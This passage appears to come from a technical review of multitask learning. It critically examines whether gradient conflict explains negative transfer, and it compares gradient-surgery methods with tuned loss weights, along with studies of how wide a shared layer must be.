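In an artificial two-task problem, every method they tested reached the optimum when the gradients conflicted but had similar lengths. When the lengths were very different, several methods stalled or missed the optimum. On Cityscapes, they applied each special method only at steps where the imbalance in length exceeded a threshold. At some thresholds, every method did better than when applied at every step. When they used a threshold on the cosine between gradients instead, only MGDA improved, and it had originally done worse than the plain sum.

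This fits the first-order analysis, where the plain sum can raise a task's loss only if the gradients conflict and differ in length. But if the difference in length is the main problem, better fixed weights may be enough to correct it.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method, IMGrad, with a plain sum that weights every task equally, but not with a fixed sum whose weights were tuned. On Cityscapes, the equally weighted sum did 22.60 per cent worse on average than separate networks, compared with 18.21 per cent for PCGrad and 6.61 per cent for IMGrad. The two losses on this dataset differ greatly, so tuned weights might have closed much of the gap. On the ten robot tasks, the plain sum succeeded only 49 per cent of the time, the same rate as in 2021, before researchers used the improved training of Kurin and colleagues.

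Their CelebA results also suggest that balance explains only part of the improvement. The average drop relative to separate networks was 4.15 per cent with equal weights, 3.17 with PCGrad, 1.46 with random weights and 1.27 with IMGrad. Random weights don't target any particular imbalance, so regularisation more naturally explains their gain. On NYUv2, though, random weights did worse than equal ones.

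Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, did include fixed weights from a grid search. They report that uneven performance across tasks was closely related to the lengths of the gradients but not to the angles between them. Scaling each loss according to the length of its gradient worked about as well as the grid search and took much less computation.

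### The remaining cost against single-task networks

Even if a tuned sum of losses matches gradient surgery, both may do worse than separate networks. Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues compared joint networks only with one another, so they could not measure this difference. Guo and colleagues also trained a separate full-size network for each task.

The experiments used NYUv2, with edge detection as a fourth task, and PASCAL-Context, a set of everyday photographs with five tasks. The next table shows the average change in performance relative to single-task networks with the same backbone, either ResNet-18 or the larger ResNet-50. FairGrad chooses updates according to a measure of fairness between tasks. Distillation trains the joint network to reproduce the features of trained single-task networks.

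| Training method | NYUv2, ResNet-18 | NYUv2, ResNet-50 | PASCAL-Context, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −2.93% | −0.22% | −4.04% |
| Tuned weights | −0.15% | +0.60% | −2.64% |
| PCGrad | −2.90% | +0.67% | −3.41% |
| CAGrad | −0.34% | +0.02% | −2.98% |
| Nash-MTL | +0.35% | +0.62% | −2.40% |
| FairGrad | +0.59% | +0.76% | −3.12% |
| Distillation | −0.16% | +1.91% | −1.32% |

Tuned weights clearly beat PCGrad in two columns and nearly matched it in the third. Nash-MTL beat tuned weights in all three, but by at most half a percentage point, and the results have no error bars. So gradient methods sometimes have a small advantage, and Nash-MTL also avoids the search for weights.

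On PASCAL-Context, all 14 joint training methods that Guo and colleagues tested did worse on average than the single-task networks. With tuned weights, all five tasks did worse than their baselines. Surface normal prediction did worse than its baseline with every method in all three settings, even when gains on other tasks made the average change positive.

Joint training also did worse than single-task training when both started from better features. Guo and colleagues initialised a vision transformer with DINOv2, a model trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, and fine-tuned all its weights. On NYUv2, a joint network with tuned weights did 18.85 per cent better than single-task networks that started from ordinary ImageNet training, while single-task networks that started from DINOv2 did 20.60 per cent better than the same baseline.

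Limited capacity could explain some of this remaining drop in performance, since the joint network on PASCAL-Context has one backbone and the single-task networks have five in total. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because distillation halved the average drop that remained after tuning, without enlarging the shared backbone.

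## Whether conflicting gradients predict worse results

Gradient surgery assumes that conflicting gradients make a network worse at its tasks. Researchers can test this by comparing the amount of conflict with results on new data. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) described the link between conflict and negative transfer as still poorly understood. Two years later, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews studied the link in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, starting with a case where they could predict which companion task would help and which would hurt.

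### A helpful companion and a harmful one

FashionMNIST is a set of small grey images of clothes in ten classes. Mueller and colleagues took half of it, 25,000 training images, as the target task for a small convolutional network. They trained the network on this task alone, then with the other half as a second task, then with a copy of that other half whose labels they had shuffled at random. Each added task had its own output head. The correctly labelled half provides more data of the same kind. The shuffled labels carry no information about the clothes, so the network can fit them only by memorising.

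The real half raised test accuracy and the shuffled copy lowered it. If conflict only stopped the network from fitting its target task, a harmed network would finish with a higher training loss but would match the single-task network's test accuracy at any training loss both reached. Mueller and colleagues plotted test accuracy against training loss throughout training and found a gap between the two networks at equal loss. The gap appeared while the training loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value of about 0.0001, and it lasted until training ended.

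They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100's 20 tasks, CelebA, Cityscapes and GLUE, a benchmark of language tasks. Joint networks generally finished with a higher training loss than single-task ones, but the tasks that joint training helped or hurt most had moved away from their baselines long before training ended.

The next table lists the CIFAR-100 tasks whose accuracy changed by clearly more than the variation between three runs. The baseline for each task is a single-task network with the same ResNet-18 backbone. Sharpness is how much the training loss can rise when every weight changes slightly.

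| Task | Change in test accuracy (points) | Change in sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Fruits and vegetables | −8.81 | +0.17 |
| Outdoor scenes | −5.11 | +0.13 |
| Large carnivores | −3.39 | +0.04 |
| Medium mammals | −2.89 | +0.05 |
| Fish | +3.49 | +0.05 |
| Invertebrates | +3.53 | +0.07 |
| Large herbivores | +3.92 | +0.05 |

Mueller and colleagues tested three properties as explanations, because earlier research had linked them to poor generalisation in single-task networks. These were sharpness, how much the gradient varies from batch to batch, and the trace of the Fisher information early in training. The trace is the average squared length of the gradient when the labels come from the network's own predictions.

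None of the three explained which tasks gained. Joint training made the solution sharper for all seven tasks in the table. The increase was the same for medium mammals, which lost accuracy, as for large herbivores, which gained accuracy. On FashionMNIST, even the network with shuffled labels had values similar to or better than those of the single-task network.

PCGrad significantly changed the accuracy of only four CIFAR-100 tasks, and it made the solution flatter for all of them, whether their accuracy rose or fell. This weakens the idea that gradient surgery helps by finding flatter minima.

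### Changing the companions

Mueller and colleagues then kept the target task fixed and varied the tasks trained with it. The three targets were the CIFAR-100 tasks for flowers, fish and one of the two vehicle groups. The team trained each target with 1, 4, 9 or 19 other randomly chosen tasks. During training, they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, which is the direction that plain joint training follows. They treated a lower cosine as more conflict.

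The table shows how strongly this cosine correlated with the three properties and with test accuracy. The paper gives the strength of each correlation but not its sign.

| Target task | Sharpness | Variation between batches | Early Fisher information | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Vehicles | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Fish | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

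In the first three columns, more conflict went with worse values. Test accuracy was barely correlated with conflict for flowers and vehicles, but the reported p-values imply 30 runs per target, so the true correlation for either could be as high as about 0.5. For fish, the correlation was strong but opposite to what gradient surgery assumes. Accuracy on fish was highest with the companions that gave the lowest cosine, even though those runs also had the worst values for the three properties.

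A flaw in the measure could produce this result, because the summed gradient includes the target's own gradient, whose share shrinks as tasks are added. Suppose K tasks have gradients of equal length ‖g‖ at right angles to one another, so that no two conflict. The target's inner product with the sum is ‖g‖², and the sum has length √K‖g‖, so the cosine is 1/√K. The cosine is therefore 0.71 for two tasks, 0.45 for five, 0.32 for ten and 0.22 for twenty. The measured cosines covered almost the same range, from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

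A low cosine may therefore mean only that the target had many companion tasks. Fish gained 3.49 points when it trained with all 19 companions, so it may have done well at low cosines because more companions helped it. The experiment shows that a task can do well even when the joint update points far from its own gradient. Showing how conflict itself affects accuracy would require varying the companions while keeping their number fixed.

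### Conflict within a single task

Gradients can also conflict when there is only one task. A network that recognises cats may have to rely on the eyes in one photograph and the paws in another, and the two photographs can pull its weights in different directions. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* to question whether conflict is specific to multitask learning.

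During training, they compared pairs of gradients from two tasks on the same image with pairs from two images for the same task. The datasets were Cityscapes with two tasks, NYUv2 with three and CelebA with 40. For each pair, they recorded the cosine similarity, the share of weights on which the gradients had opposite signs, and the similarity of the gradients' lengths. They measured length similarity with Φ from PCGrad's second theorem, which is 1 for equal lengths and about 0.2 if one gradient is ten times as long as the other.

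On Cityscapes, the whole spread of gradient cosines between tasks lay inside the spread between images. On CelebA, the spread between images mostly lay inside the spread between tasks. The share of parameters whose gradients had opposite signs was similar for pairs of tasks and pairs of images in every experiment. Gradient lengths, however, were less similar on average between two tasks than between two images in every combination of dataset and network, and the difference stayed about the same throughout training. This supports balancing the tasks with fixed weights.

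Since single-task networks learn well despite this much conflict, conflict on individual images can't be enough to cause harm. But the comparison is limited, as Elich and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a coarse indicator. Conflicts between images largely cancel when training averages over many images, but the average gradients of two tasks can keep opposing each other.

Elich and colleagues also repeated a two-weight problem from 2021 on which plain training had failed and CAGrad had succeeded. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.1, training on the plain sum of the losses reached the best point from every start within 709 steps, while CAGrad needed up to 802 and PCGrad up to 34,175. At the original learning rate of 0.001, the plain sum did not reach that point from every start in 100,000 steps. The gradients conflict in the same places at both learning rates because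 the loss surface is the same, so the step size determined whether the conflict stopped the network from learning.

### Harm without measured conflict

Multitask training can also hurt results when researchers measure almost no gradient conflict. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained a small network to predict three properties of an alloy from 21 numbers describing its composition and atoms. Of the 54,028 samples, 52,388 had a value for electrical resistivity, 800 had a value for hardness, and 840 had a label for whether the alloy forms a glass instead of a crystal. These counts add up to the total, so no sample has more than one label.

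Kang reports that joint training lowered R², the share of a property's variation that the predictions account for, from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness. Yet the average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.028. That average is indistinguishable from zero, though Kang calls it slight conflict.

The low cosine may come from the way Kang measured it. Each batch had 32 samples, and only 560 of the 37,818 training samples had a hardness value. About 62 per cent of random batches would therefore contain no hardness values and give no hardness gradient. Kang doesn't explain how the average cosine treats these batches, and counting them as zero would pull it towards zero. Zhang and Cheng's objection also applies, because the two gradients always come from different alloys.

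The paper's abstract gives a different figure, an angle of 66 to 75 degrees between the gradients. Kang calculated this angle from the slopes of two formulas, c(1 − c) for resistivity and a power of c for hardness, where c is an element's concentration, and did not measure it in the network. An angle below 90 degrees also means that the directions partly agree. When the hardness formula is the square root of c, the length of its slope in the cosine's denominator is infinite, so the 66-degree figure depends on where the numerical calculation stops near zero.

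The size of the harm changes from one of Kang's experiments to the next, as the R² values in this table show.

| Experiment | Resistivity alone | Resistivity, joint | Hardness alone | Hardness, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.724 |
| Smaller task weights | – | 0.874 | – | 0.761 |
| Varying the amount of resistivity data: all samples | – | – | – | 0.668 |
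| Varying the amount of resistivity data: 5,000 samples | – | – | – | 0.866 |
| Transfer from resistivity to hardness | – | – | 0.868 | – |
| Test with a derived property | – | 0.897 | – | – |

In the last row, the joint network learned the same three tasks as in the main comparison and showed no negative transfer for resistivity, where it matched the single-task result. The hardness baseline also varies, from 0.832 to 0.868. Joint training worsened hardness predictions in every run with all the resistivity data, but with only 5,000 resistivity samples, the joint network matched the stronger baseline.

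The task weights probably caused part of the harm. Kang multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to make up for the small number of hardness samples, but the loss formula already averages each task over its own labelled samples. If the formula is applied to each batch separately, a single hardness sample in a batch counts 65 times as much as the average of all the resistivity samples in that batch. Kang acknowledges that this weighting made training unstable, and both tasks did better in the runs with a weight of 10.

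The transfer experiment is good evidence against the idea that the two properties need incompatible features. Kang trained a backbone on resistivity alone, froze it and trained only a new head for hardness. This network reached an R² of 0.860, not significantly below the 0.868 of a network trained on hardness from the start, and far above the R² of joint training on the full data. Kang concludes that resistivity features don't help with hardness, but those features predicted hardness almost as well as features trained on hardness did. Repeating the test with a frozen backbone of random weights would show how much of this accuracy came from training on resistivity and how much from the 21 inputs.

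PCGrad raised the hardness score from 0.761 to 0.855 and lowered the resistivity score from 0.874 to 0.852. Kang takes this as proof that conflict had caused the harm. But at a cosine of −0.028, one standard deviation below the average, the projection removes less than 3 per cent of a gradient's length. Either some batches had much stronger conflicts than the average cosine suggests, or PCGrad helped in some other way, such as by changing the balance between the tasks.

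### Spurious content in the shared features

If conflict doesn't predict harm, the harm may come from the shared features. In *CORE-MTL*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that a shared layer mixes content the tasks need, such as the shape of a room, with nuisance content, such as its lighting. The heads then learn shortcuts from the nuisance content, and the tasks interfere. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) made the related argument that information that truly determines one task's answer can mislead another task in the same network.

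Wu and colleagues regard gradient conflict as a symptom and cite *Recon* in support, but *Recon* calls conflicting gradients a known cause of difficulty in joint training.

The method divides the backbone's output into two streams, and the task heads can read only the first. A decoder rebuilds the image from both streams, which encourages the second to hold whatever the tasks don't need. A penalty discourages linear dependence between the streams. Training also combines the first stream of one image with a second stream drawn from other images, decodes the result into a new image, and requires the network to give the first image's answers for the new one.

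On NYUv2, the method raised segmentation overlap from 53.2 per cent with plain joint training to 56.9 per cent, and reduced the depth error from 0.391 to 0.354. But plain joint training had done almost no harm for the method to remove. It already beat the single-task networks on 12 of the 13 measures across NYUv2 and Cityscapes, and on the other, the mean error of surface normals, it was worse by only 0.02 degrees. These results therefore can't show that mixed features cause negative transfer.

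Wu and colleagues also added the parts one at a time on NYUv2:

| Network | Segmentation overlap | Depth error | Mean error of normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 52.5% | 0.442 | 25.6° |
| With two streams | 53.5% | 0.381 | 23.3° |
| With the decoder | 54.2% | 0.383 | 23.2° |
| With the independence penalty | 55.5% | 0.388 | 23.9° |
| With the recombined images | 56.9% | 0.354 | 22.5° |

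Splitting the output into two streams gave about 70 per cent of the total improvement in depth and about three quarters of the improvement in normals. At that stage no loss depends on the second stream, so nothing trains it to absorb the nuisance content, and the split must have helped for another reason. The independence penalty, which is meant to separate the two kinds of content, improved segmentation but worsened depth and normals. Plain joint training also did worse here than in the main comparison, where its depth error was 0.391, which makes the gain from the split look larger.

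The recombined images brought the largest later gains. They work like data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of images, and might help a single-task network just as much. The main comparison doesn't include a single-task network with these additions. If nuisance content harms joint training in particular, removing it should help joint networks more than single-task ones.

On CelebA, Wu and colleagues found cosines near zero between the gradients of the attribute tasks and the gradient for reconstructing the image. This result doesn't concern conflict between the attribute tasks. The cosines between attribute tasks did not vanish, and they formed blocks of related tasks.

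Their theorem covers a simplified linear model in which the data change between training and testing. If the representation mixes useful and nuisance factors, there is some task and some change in the nuisance factors for which the error must rise, however the tasks are weighted. This result doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so a single-task network with mixed features would face the same limit. The mixing in the model is a rotation, which a linear head can undo if it can read the whole representation. So the theorem doesn't show that mixing useful and nuisance factors makes joint training worse than separate training.

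### What a gradient cosine leaves out

All these studies measure gradients on the network's weights, but the same features can come from many different sets of weights. Suppose a network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Halving all the weights into one unit, including its bias, and doubling the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same, but it doubles the gradient on the incoming weights and halves the gradient on the outgoing ones.

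Suppose the incoming weights contributed −1 to the inner product of two tasks' gradients, and the outgoing weights contributed 2. The total was 1, so the tasks agreed. After the rescaling, the contributions are −4 and 0.5, so the total is −3.5 and the tasks conflict. The cosine correctly describes what a small step of plain gradient descent would do from each set of weights, but it can't measure how far the tasks disagree about features, because the features are the same except for the scale of one unit.

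The spread of gradient cosines also depends on the network's design. Elich and colleagues compared two networks with similar numbers of shared weights, and the one with more task-specific weights had a narrower spread, both between tasks and between images.

Noise from small batches usually pushes the cosine towards zero. If the noise in each task's gradient is independent and has r times the squared length of the true gradient, the measured cosine in a network with many weights is about the true one divided by 1 + r. This is because the noise lengthens both gradients but hardly affects their inner product on average. At r = 9, a true cosine of −0.6 appears as −0.06. Averaging the cosines of many batches makes the estimate steadier but leaves it too close to zero. To correct this, researchers would have to average each task's gradients before computing the cosine. When both tasks use the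 same images, their noise can also be correlated, which can push the cosine either way.

The result also depends on when researchers measure conflict, and an average over the whole run mixes early and late training. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Royer, Blankevoort and Bejnordi, in which conflict near the end of training was unrelated to generalisation and conflict at the beginning was only partly correlated with transfer. This makes sense if the differences in accuracy arise early, since two tasks that the network has learned well can still have opposite gradients at the end.

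Studies also define conflict differently. *PiKE* (2025) counts a conflict only when a task's gradient opposes the gradient of the overall loss, and reports that this rarely happens when large language models train. Two tasks' gradients can oppose each other without meeting this definition, as in the two-weight backbone with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2), where the joint step still lowered both losses. One study may therefore report a low rate of conflict and another a high rate for similar networks.

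The cosine can also be a misleading measure of whether tasks share features. Suppose two tasks each predict a number from the same feature, which has a value of 1 for some image, and both heads multiply it by 1, so both predictions are 1. If the correct answers are 0.9 and 1.1, lowering the feature's value would reduce the first task's error, and raising it would reduce the second's. Their gradients on the backbone are exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1, although both tasks use the same feature and both predictions are nearly right. If each task instead had its own backbone weights, the cosine would be zero.

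## How wide a shared layer must be

A small linear network shows how too little capacity causes negative transfer, because one can calculate exactly how much each extra unit in the shared layer helps.

### One unit for two tasks

Suppose the inputs x are lists of uncorrelated numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Task 1 is to predict t₁·x and task 2 is to predict t₂·x, where t₁ and t₂ are vectors of length 1 with an angle of 60 degrees between them. The shared layer has a single unit that computes u·x, where u also has length 1. Each head multiplies the unit's output by a number a. For a task with target t, the average squared error is

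‖t − au‖² = 1 − 2a(t·u) + a²

The best head uses a = t·u, which leaves a loss of 1 − (t·u)².

If u points along t₁, the first task has no loss and the second has a loss of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Turning u towards t₂ raises the first loss and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest halfway, where u is 30 degrees from both targets and each task has a loss of 0.25. A single-task network with one unit would have no loss, so both tasks do worse than a baseline of the same size.

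With the heads held fixed, each task's gradient with respect to u is −2a(t − au). At the halfway point, which minimises the summed loss, the two gradients cancel, so their cosine is −1. Gradient surgery can't help here because u is already at its best value. PCGrad would remove both gradients and leave u unchanged.

A second unit solves the problem. With one unit along t₁ and another along t₂, both losses are zero, and so are both gradients.

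How much the second unit helps depends on the angle between the targets. For an angle φ of up to 90 degrees, the best single unit leaves each task with a loss of sin²(φ/2), which is about 0.008 at 10 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees.

### When extra width removes the benefit

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analyse networks of this kind with k tasks and r shared units. If the targets are all at right angles and there are fewer units than tasks, the smallest possible total loss is k − r, so each missing unit adds as much loss as giving up one task completely. A missing unit adds less when the targets overlap, as in the 60-degree example, where it adds 0.5 to the total loss.

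If the shared layer's width r is at least the number of tasks k, each task can have its own unit, as in the linear network of Hu and colleagues. Wu, Zhang and Ré prove that joint training then has an optimum at which the network makes the same predictions for each task as a network trained on that task alone. They extend the argument to ReLU networks whose shared layer is as wide as all the single-task layers combined.

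At such an optimum, tasks neither harm nor help each other. Suppose each task has 1,000 training examples with 100 inputs each, and the training answers contain random noise with a variance of 1. A network trained on one task fits some of that noise, which adds about 0.1 to its error on new data. If both tasks have the same target, a single shared unit learns its direction from all 2,000 examples, and the added error falls to about 0.05. With two units, the network can fit each task's noise separately, and the added error returns to about 0.1.

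If the targets are 10 degrees apart, sharing one unit adds 0.008 to each task's error but still saves about 0.05, so one unit is better than two. At 60 degrees it adds 0.25, and two units are better. The best width therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the tasks.

This theorem concerns exact minima of the training loss. Weight decay can preserve some sharing in a wide layer, because using one unit for two similar tasks takes smaller weights than using two.

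A narrow shared layer can cause negative transfer even when tasks have similar targets. In one of the paper's simulations, two tasks had almost the same target (cosine similarity 0.96). Training with the second task helped the first when both tasks' inputs varied mostly along the same directions. When the second task's inputs varied mostly along other directions, training with it made the first task's performance worse until the second task had many more examples.

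Wu, Zhang and Ré also tested shared layers with widths from 5 to 500 on six text classification tasks, using an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. The joint network did best at a width of 100, while the best widths for the six single-task networks added up to 1,205. Average accuracy was 85.1 per cent for the joint network and 82.6 per cent for the single-task ones.

Two tasks got worse, though. Accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones fell from 91.5 to 89.5 per cent, and accuracy at classifying types of question fell from 85.7 to 78.7 per cent. The largest gains were on two sets of film reviews, one of which extends the other. The team split each dataset at random, so some test sentences from one set may have appeared in the training data of the other. The remaining four tasks did 0.8 points worse on average. So although a width of 100 gave the best average,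 it was either too narrow for some tasks or made them share a layer with unsuitable ones.

### The Bell Boundary

In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, a preprint from October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues try to find the width at which a shared layer becomes sufficient. They borrow a test that physicists use to study correlations between distant particles.

Each input consists of four bits, X₁ to X₄. Task a₁ is to report X₁, and task a₂ is to report whether X₁ and X₂ differ (exclusive or). Tasks b₁ and b₂ do the same with X₃ and X₄. The team trained a separate network on each of the four pairs of one a task and one b task. Every network had one shared layer of ReLU units, whose width ranged from 1 to 20, with 100 random seeds at each width. The team used all 16 possible inputs for both training and testing, so the experiment measures how well the networks fit the tasks, not how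 well they generalise.

For each input, a task scores +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Eᵢⱼ is the average product of the two scores in the network trained on aᵢ and bⱼ. The statistic is

S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂

Suppose a task's partner never affects whether the task's answer to a given input is right. Each input then has four fixed scores, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, and contributes A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂) to S. One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so S must lie between −2 and 2. A value above 2 shows that some answers depended on the partner.

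| Width | Accuracy on a₂ with b₁ | Accuracy on a₂ with b₂ | S | Runs with almost no training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 2.31 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.04 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 95% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 7 to 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

Wu, Zhao and colleagues call the return from above 2 the Bell Boundary and take it as a sign that the layer is now wide enough for the tasks to be compatible.

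Perfect accuracy gives S = 2, because all four averages are then 1, and 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. From width 7 onwards, S shows only that every network has learned both of its tasks.

The peak at width 3 reflects ordinary interference between tasks. Accuracy on a₂ was 0.96 when its partner was b₁ and 0.88 when it was b₂, so the partner matters. Computing S from the average accuracies alone, assuming that errors on the two tasks are independent, gives 2.27, close to the measured 2.31. In physics, the test is valuable because the results on each side look the same whatever the other side measures, so only the correlations can reveal a problem, whereas here the accuracies reveal it directly. The paper acknowledges that S combines four separately trained networks and that a single network can never exceed 2.

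S also does not rise and fall with the amount of interference. At width 2, accuracy on a₂ with b₁ was only 0.74, although two ReLU units are enough to compute exclusive or exactly. Yet S was below 2, because interference had lowered E₁₂ and E₂₁ as well as E₂₂. S exceeds 2 when the hardest pair does badly and the other pairs do well.

The networks succeeded at the widths expected from partitioned features, where each task has its own units. Reporting a bit takes one unit and exclusive or takes two, so separate units would require a total width of 2 for the easy pair, 3 for the mixed pairs and 4 for the hard pair. Accuracy was perfect for the easy pair from width 2, nearly perfect for the mixed pairs at width 3, and 0.98 for the hard pair at width 4. The a tasks and b tasks use different bits, so they had no features to share.

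About half of the runs at width 4 learned all the pairs almost perfectly, so four units were enough. The other runs failed because training did not find those solutions. The extra units between widths 4 and 7 therefore helped optimisation, and the boundary is not purely a limit on what the layer can represent. The gradients were most opposed at width 3, with an average cosine of about −0.81, but the average stayed negative even at widths where the networks made no errors.

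### The same test in larger models

The team repeated the test with images that each contain two handwritten digits. Task a₁ is to say whether the left digit is a 0, and b₁ is to say whether the right digit is a 1. Tasks a₂ and b₂ are to name the left and right digits. In a four-layer convolutional network 32 channels wide, S reached 2.96, and training accuracy on a₂ was 98.8 per cent when it was trained with b₁ but 61.9 per cent when it was trained with b₂. With 64 channels, accuracy on a₂ was above 98 per cent in both cases.

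Here the accuracies alone would give an S of about 2.6. For S to reach 2.96, E₂₂ must have been about −0.3, whereas independent errors would make it slightly positive. The network therefore tended to classify one digit in an image correctly and the other incorrectly. This is a sign of competition that the average accuracies don't reveal, although E₂₂ alone is enough to show it.

In the language experiments, the team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a trained network and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. The correction passes through r intermediate values, and r, called the rank, takes the place of the width. With four varied tasks, S peaked at 2.22 in BERT, an older language model, and at 2.05 in Qwen3-8B, a newer one with about 8 billion parameters. In both models, S was back to about 2.00 by rank 16.

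Each language task has its own texts, so the team paired examples from different tasks at random. Success on one text is therefore unrelated to success on the other, so S contains almost no information beyond the accuracies. The accuracies do show some interference. In BERT at rank 1, E₂₂ would have been about 0.21 if neither task's accuracy had depended on its partner task, but it was −0.08.

When the four tasks were the same paraphrase test in English, French, Japanese and Korean, S rose from 1.47 towards 2 and never exceeded it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that similar tasks fit into a shared layer more easily. But if interference affects all four pairs equally, each Eᵢⱼ has the same value c, and S is 2c, which cannot exceed 2 however bad the interference is.

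All of this comes from one preprint. The language results use three seeds per setting, the significance tests do not correct for the number of settings, and no reported comparison includes a single-task network. The evidence that partners affect each other in narrow layers is convincing, but S adds little information to a table of accuracies.

### Capacity measured in bits

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, describes the limit in terms of information instead of units. Let Z be the output of the shared layer and Y₁ to Y_T the correct labels for T tasks. I(Z; Y₁) is the number of bits that Z reveals about the first label. The redundancy R of the labels is the uncertainty about each label taken separately, added up, minus the uncertainty about all of them together. It is zero if the labels are independent. Khan shows that

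I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Y_T) = I(Z; Y₁, …, Y_T) + R − Δ

The left side is the information available to the separate heads. The first term on the right is the information Z carries about all the labels jointly, which can't exceed the layer's capacity C. The last term, Δ, is the redundancy that remains among the labels once Z is known, and Khan interprets it as interference that the shared layer does not resolve.

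Suppose there are two labels, each as random as a coin toss, and the layer can hold one bit. The next table gives three cases, with all quantities in bits.

| Labels | What the layer holds | Joint information | R | Δ | Total for the separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | The common label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent | The first label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | Whether the two labels differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

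One bit can serve both tasks if their labels are identical, but if the labels are independent, a bit used for one task can't be used for the other. In the last row, the layer holds a full bit about the pair of labels but gives neither head any information about its own label.

The middle row shows a problem with calling Δ interference. Δ is zero there even though the second task gets nothing from the layer, which is its worst possible result. The identity is correct, but Δ measures how the labels still depend on one another, not how much any task has lost.

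Since Δ is never negative, the identity implies that the separate heads can receive at most C + R bits in total. To give each of T tasks at least b bits, the layer therefore needs a capacity C of at least Tb − R. For example, ten tasks that need half a bit each require at least 5 bits of capacity if they are independent, but at least 2 if their labels have a redundancy of 3 bits. For independent tasks, the required capacity grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as width does in the linear network with targets at right angles.

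The number of bits a shared layer must carry doesn't determine how many units it needs, however. In the four-bit experiment, a single ReLU unit could compute X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃ + 8X₄, which has a different value for each of the 16 inputs and so holds all the information in the input. But a head that compares this value with one threshold could recover only X₄. The narrow networks failed because simple heads could not compute the correct outputs from the shared layer, and a limit on information doesn't capture this.

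Khan tested the theory with LoRA on BERT, using rank as a stand-in for capacity. One experiment used 12 emotion labels for short texts. The score was the chance that the model ranks a text with the emotion above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. With one correction shared by all the labels, the score fell from 0.744 at rank 4 to 0.708 at rank 8 and 0.682 at rank 32. When the labels were split into groups, each with its own correction, the score stayed between 0.804 and 0.821 for total ranks from 8 to 32.

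A correction of rank 32 can represent everything that one of rank 4 can, so the lower score cannot be due to too little rank. Poor optimisation or overfitting is a more likely cause. On eight language tasks from GLUE, the average score with one shared correction stayed between 0.709 and 0.715 from rank 2 to rank 64. With a separate correction for each task, the average rose from 0.720 at a total rank of 8 to 0.730 at a total rank of 64.

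Khan predicts that a shared correction will stop improving early because its information grows slowly with rank. The flat GLUE scores fit this prediction, but they would also be flat if rank had never limited performance. Besides changing capacity, separate corrections give each group its own features in every corrected layer and prevent other groups' gradients from affecting those features.

The groups were based on gradient similarity, and Khan proves a result that partly justifies this choice. In a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the cosine between suitably rescaled gradients at the start of training has the same sign as the correlation between the labels. The two targets 60 degrees apart fit this result, since the cosine between their gradients is about 0.5 while both heads are small and equal. The cosine is −1 once a single shared unit reaches the best compromise between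 the targets. It can therefore reflect how similar two tasks are early in training and a lack of capacity in the shared layer later on.

### Room for separate features

A wider layer can stop tasks from interfering even when they share no features. The four-bit tasks are the clearest case, because a and b have no useful feature to share, yet seven units were always enough for both. Separate features may also explain why segmentation stopped harming edge detection in the larger Taskonomy network.

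Even a complete description of the units may not show whether features are common or separate. In the linear example, one solution has a unit along t₁ and a unit along t₂. Another has a unit along p, the direction halfway between the targets, and a unit along q, at right angles to p in the same plane. The targets are then

t₁ = 0.87p + 0.5q

t₂ = 0.87p − 0.5q

Both solutions make identical predictions. A search for specialised units would find two in the first network and none in the second.

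Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse in Multi-Task Learning*, report a similar mixture in trained classifiers. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network, late in training, to give all the examples of a class nearly the same features. They find that when one network classifies the same inputs for several tasks, the shared features converge to a scaled sum of weight vectors, one from each task's head, corresponding to the correct label. These vectors align more closely when the tasks are correlated. A shared layer can therefore be divided among tasks even if every unit is active for every task.

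The extra width that each new task needs is a better test of whether tasks share features. If a third target lies in the same plane as t₁ and t₂, the two existing units can fit all three tasks perfectly. If it lies outside that plane, the layer needs a third unit.

In this example, the two-unit layer works equally well for every target in that plane, meaning any target that can be built from the two it was trained on, however the units are arranged. The layer is useless for a target at right angles to the plane, because even the best head can do no better than always predicting zero.

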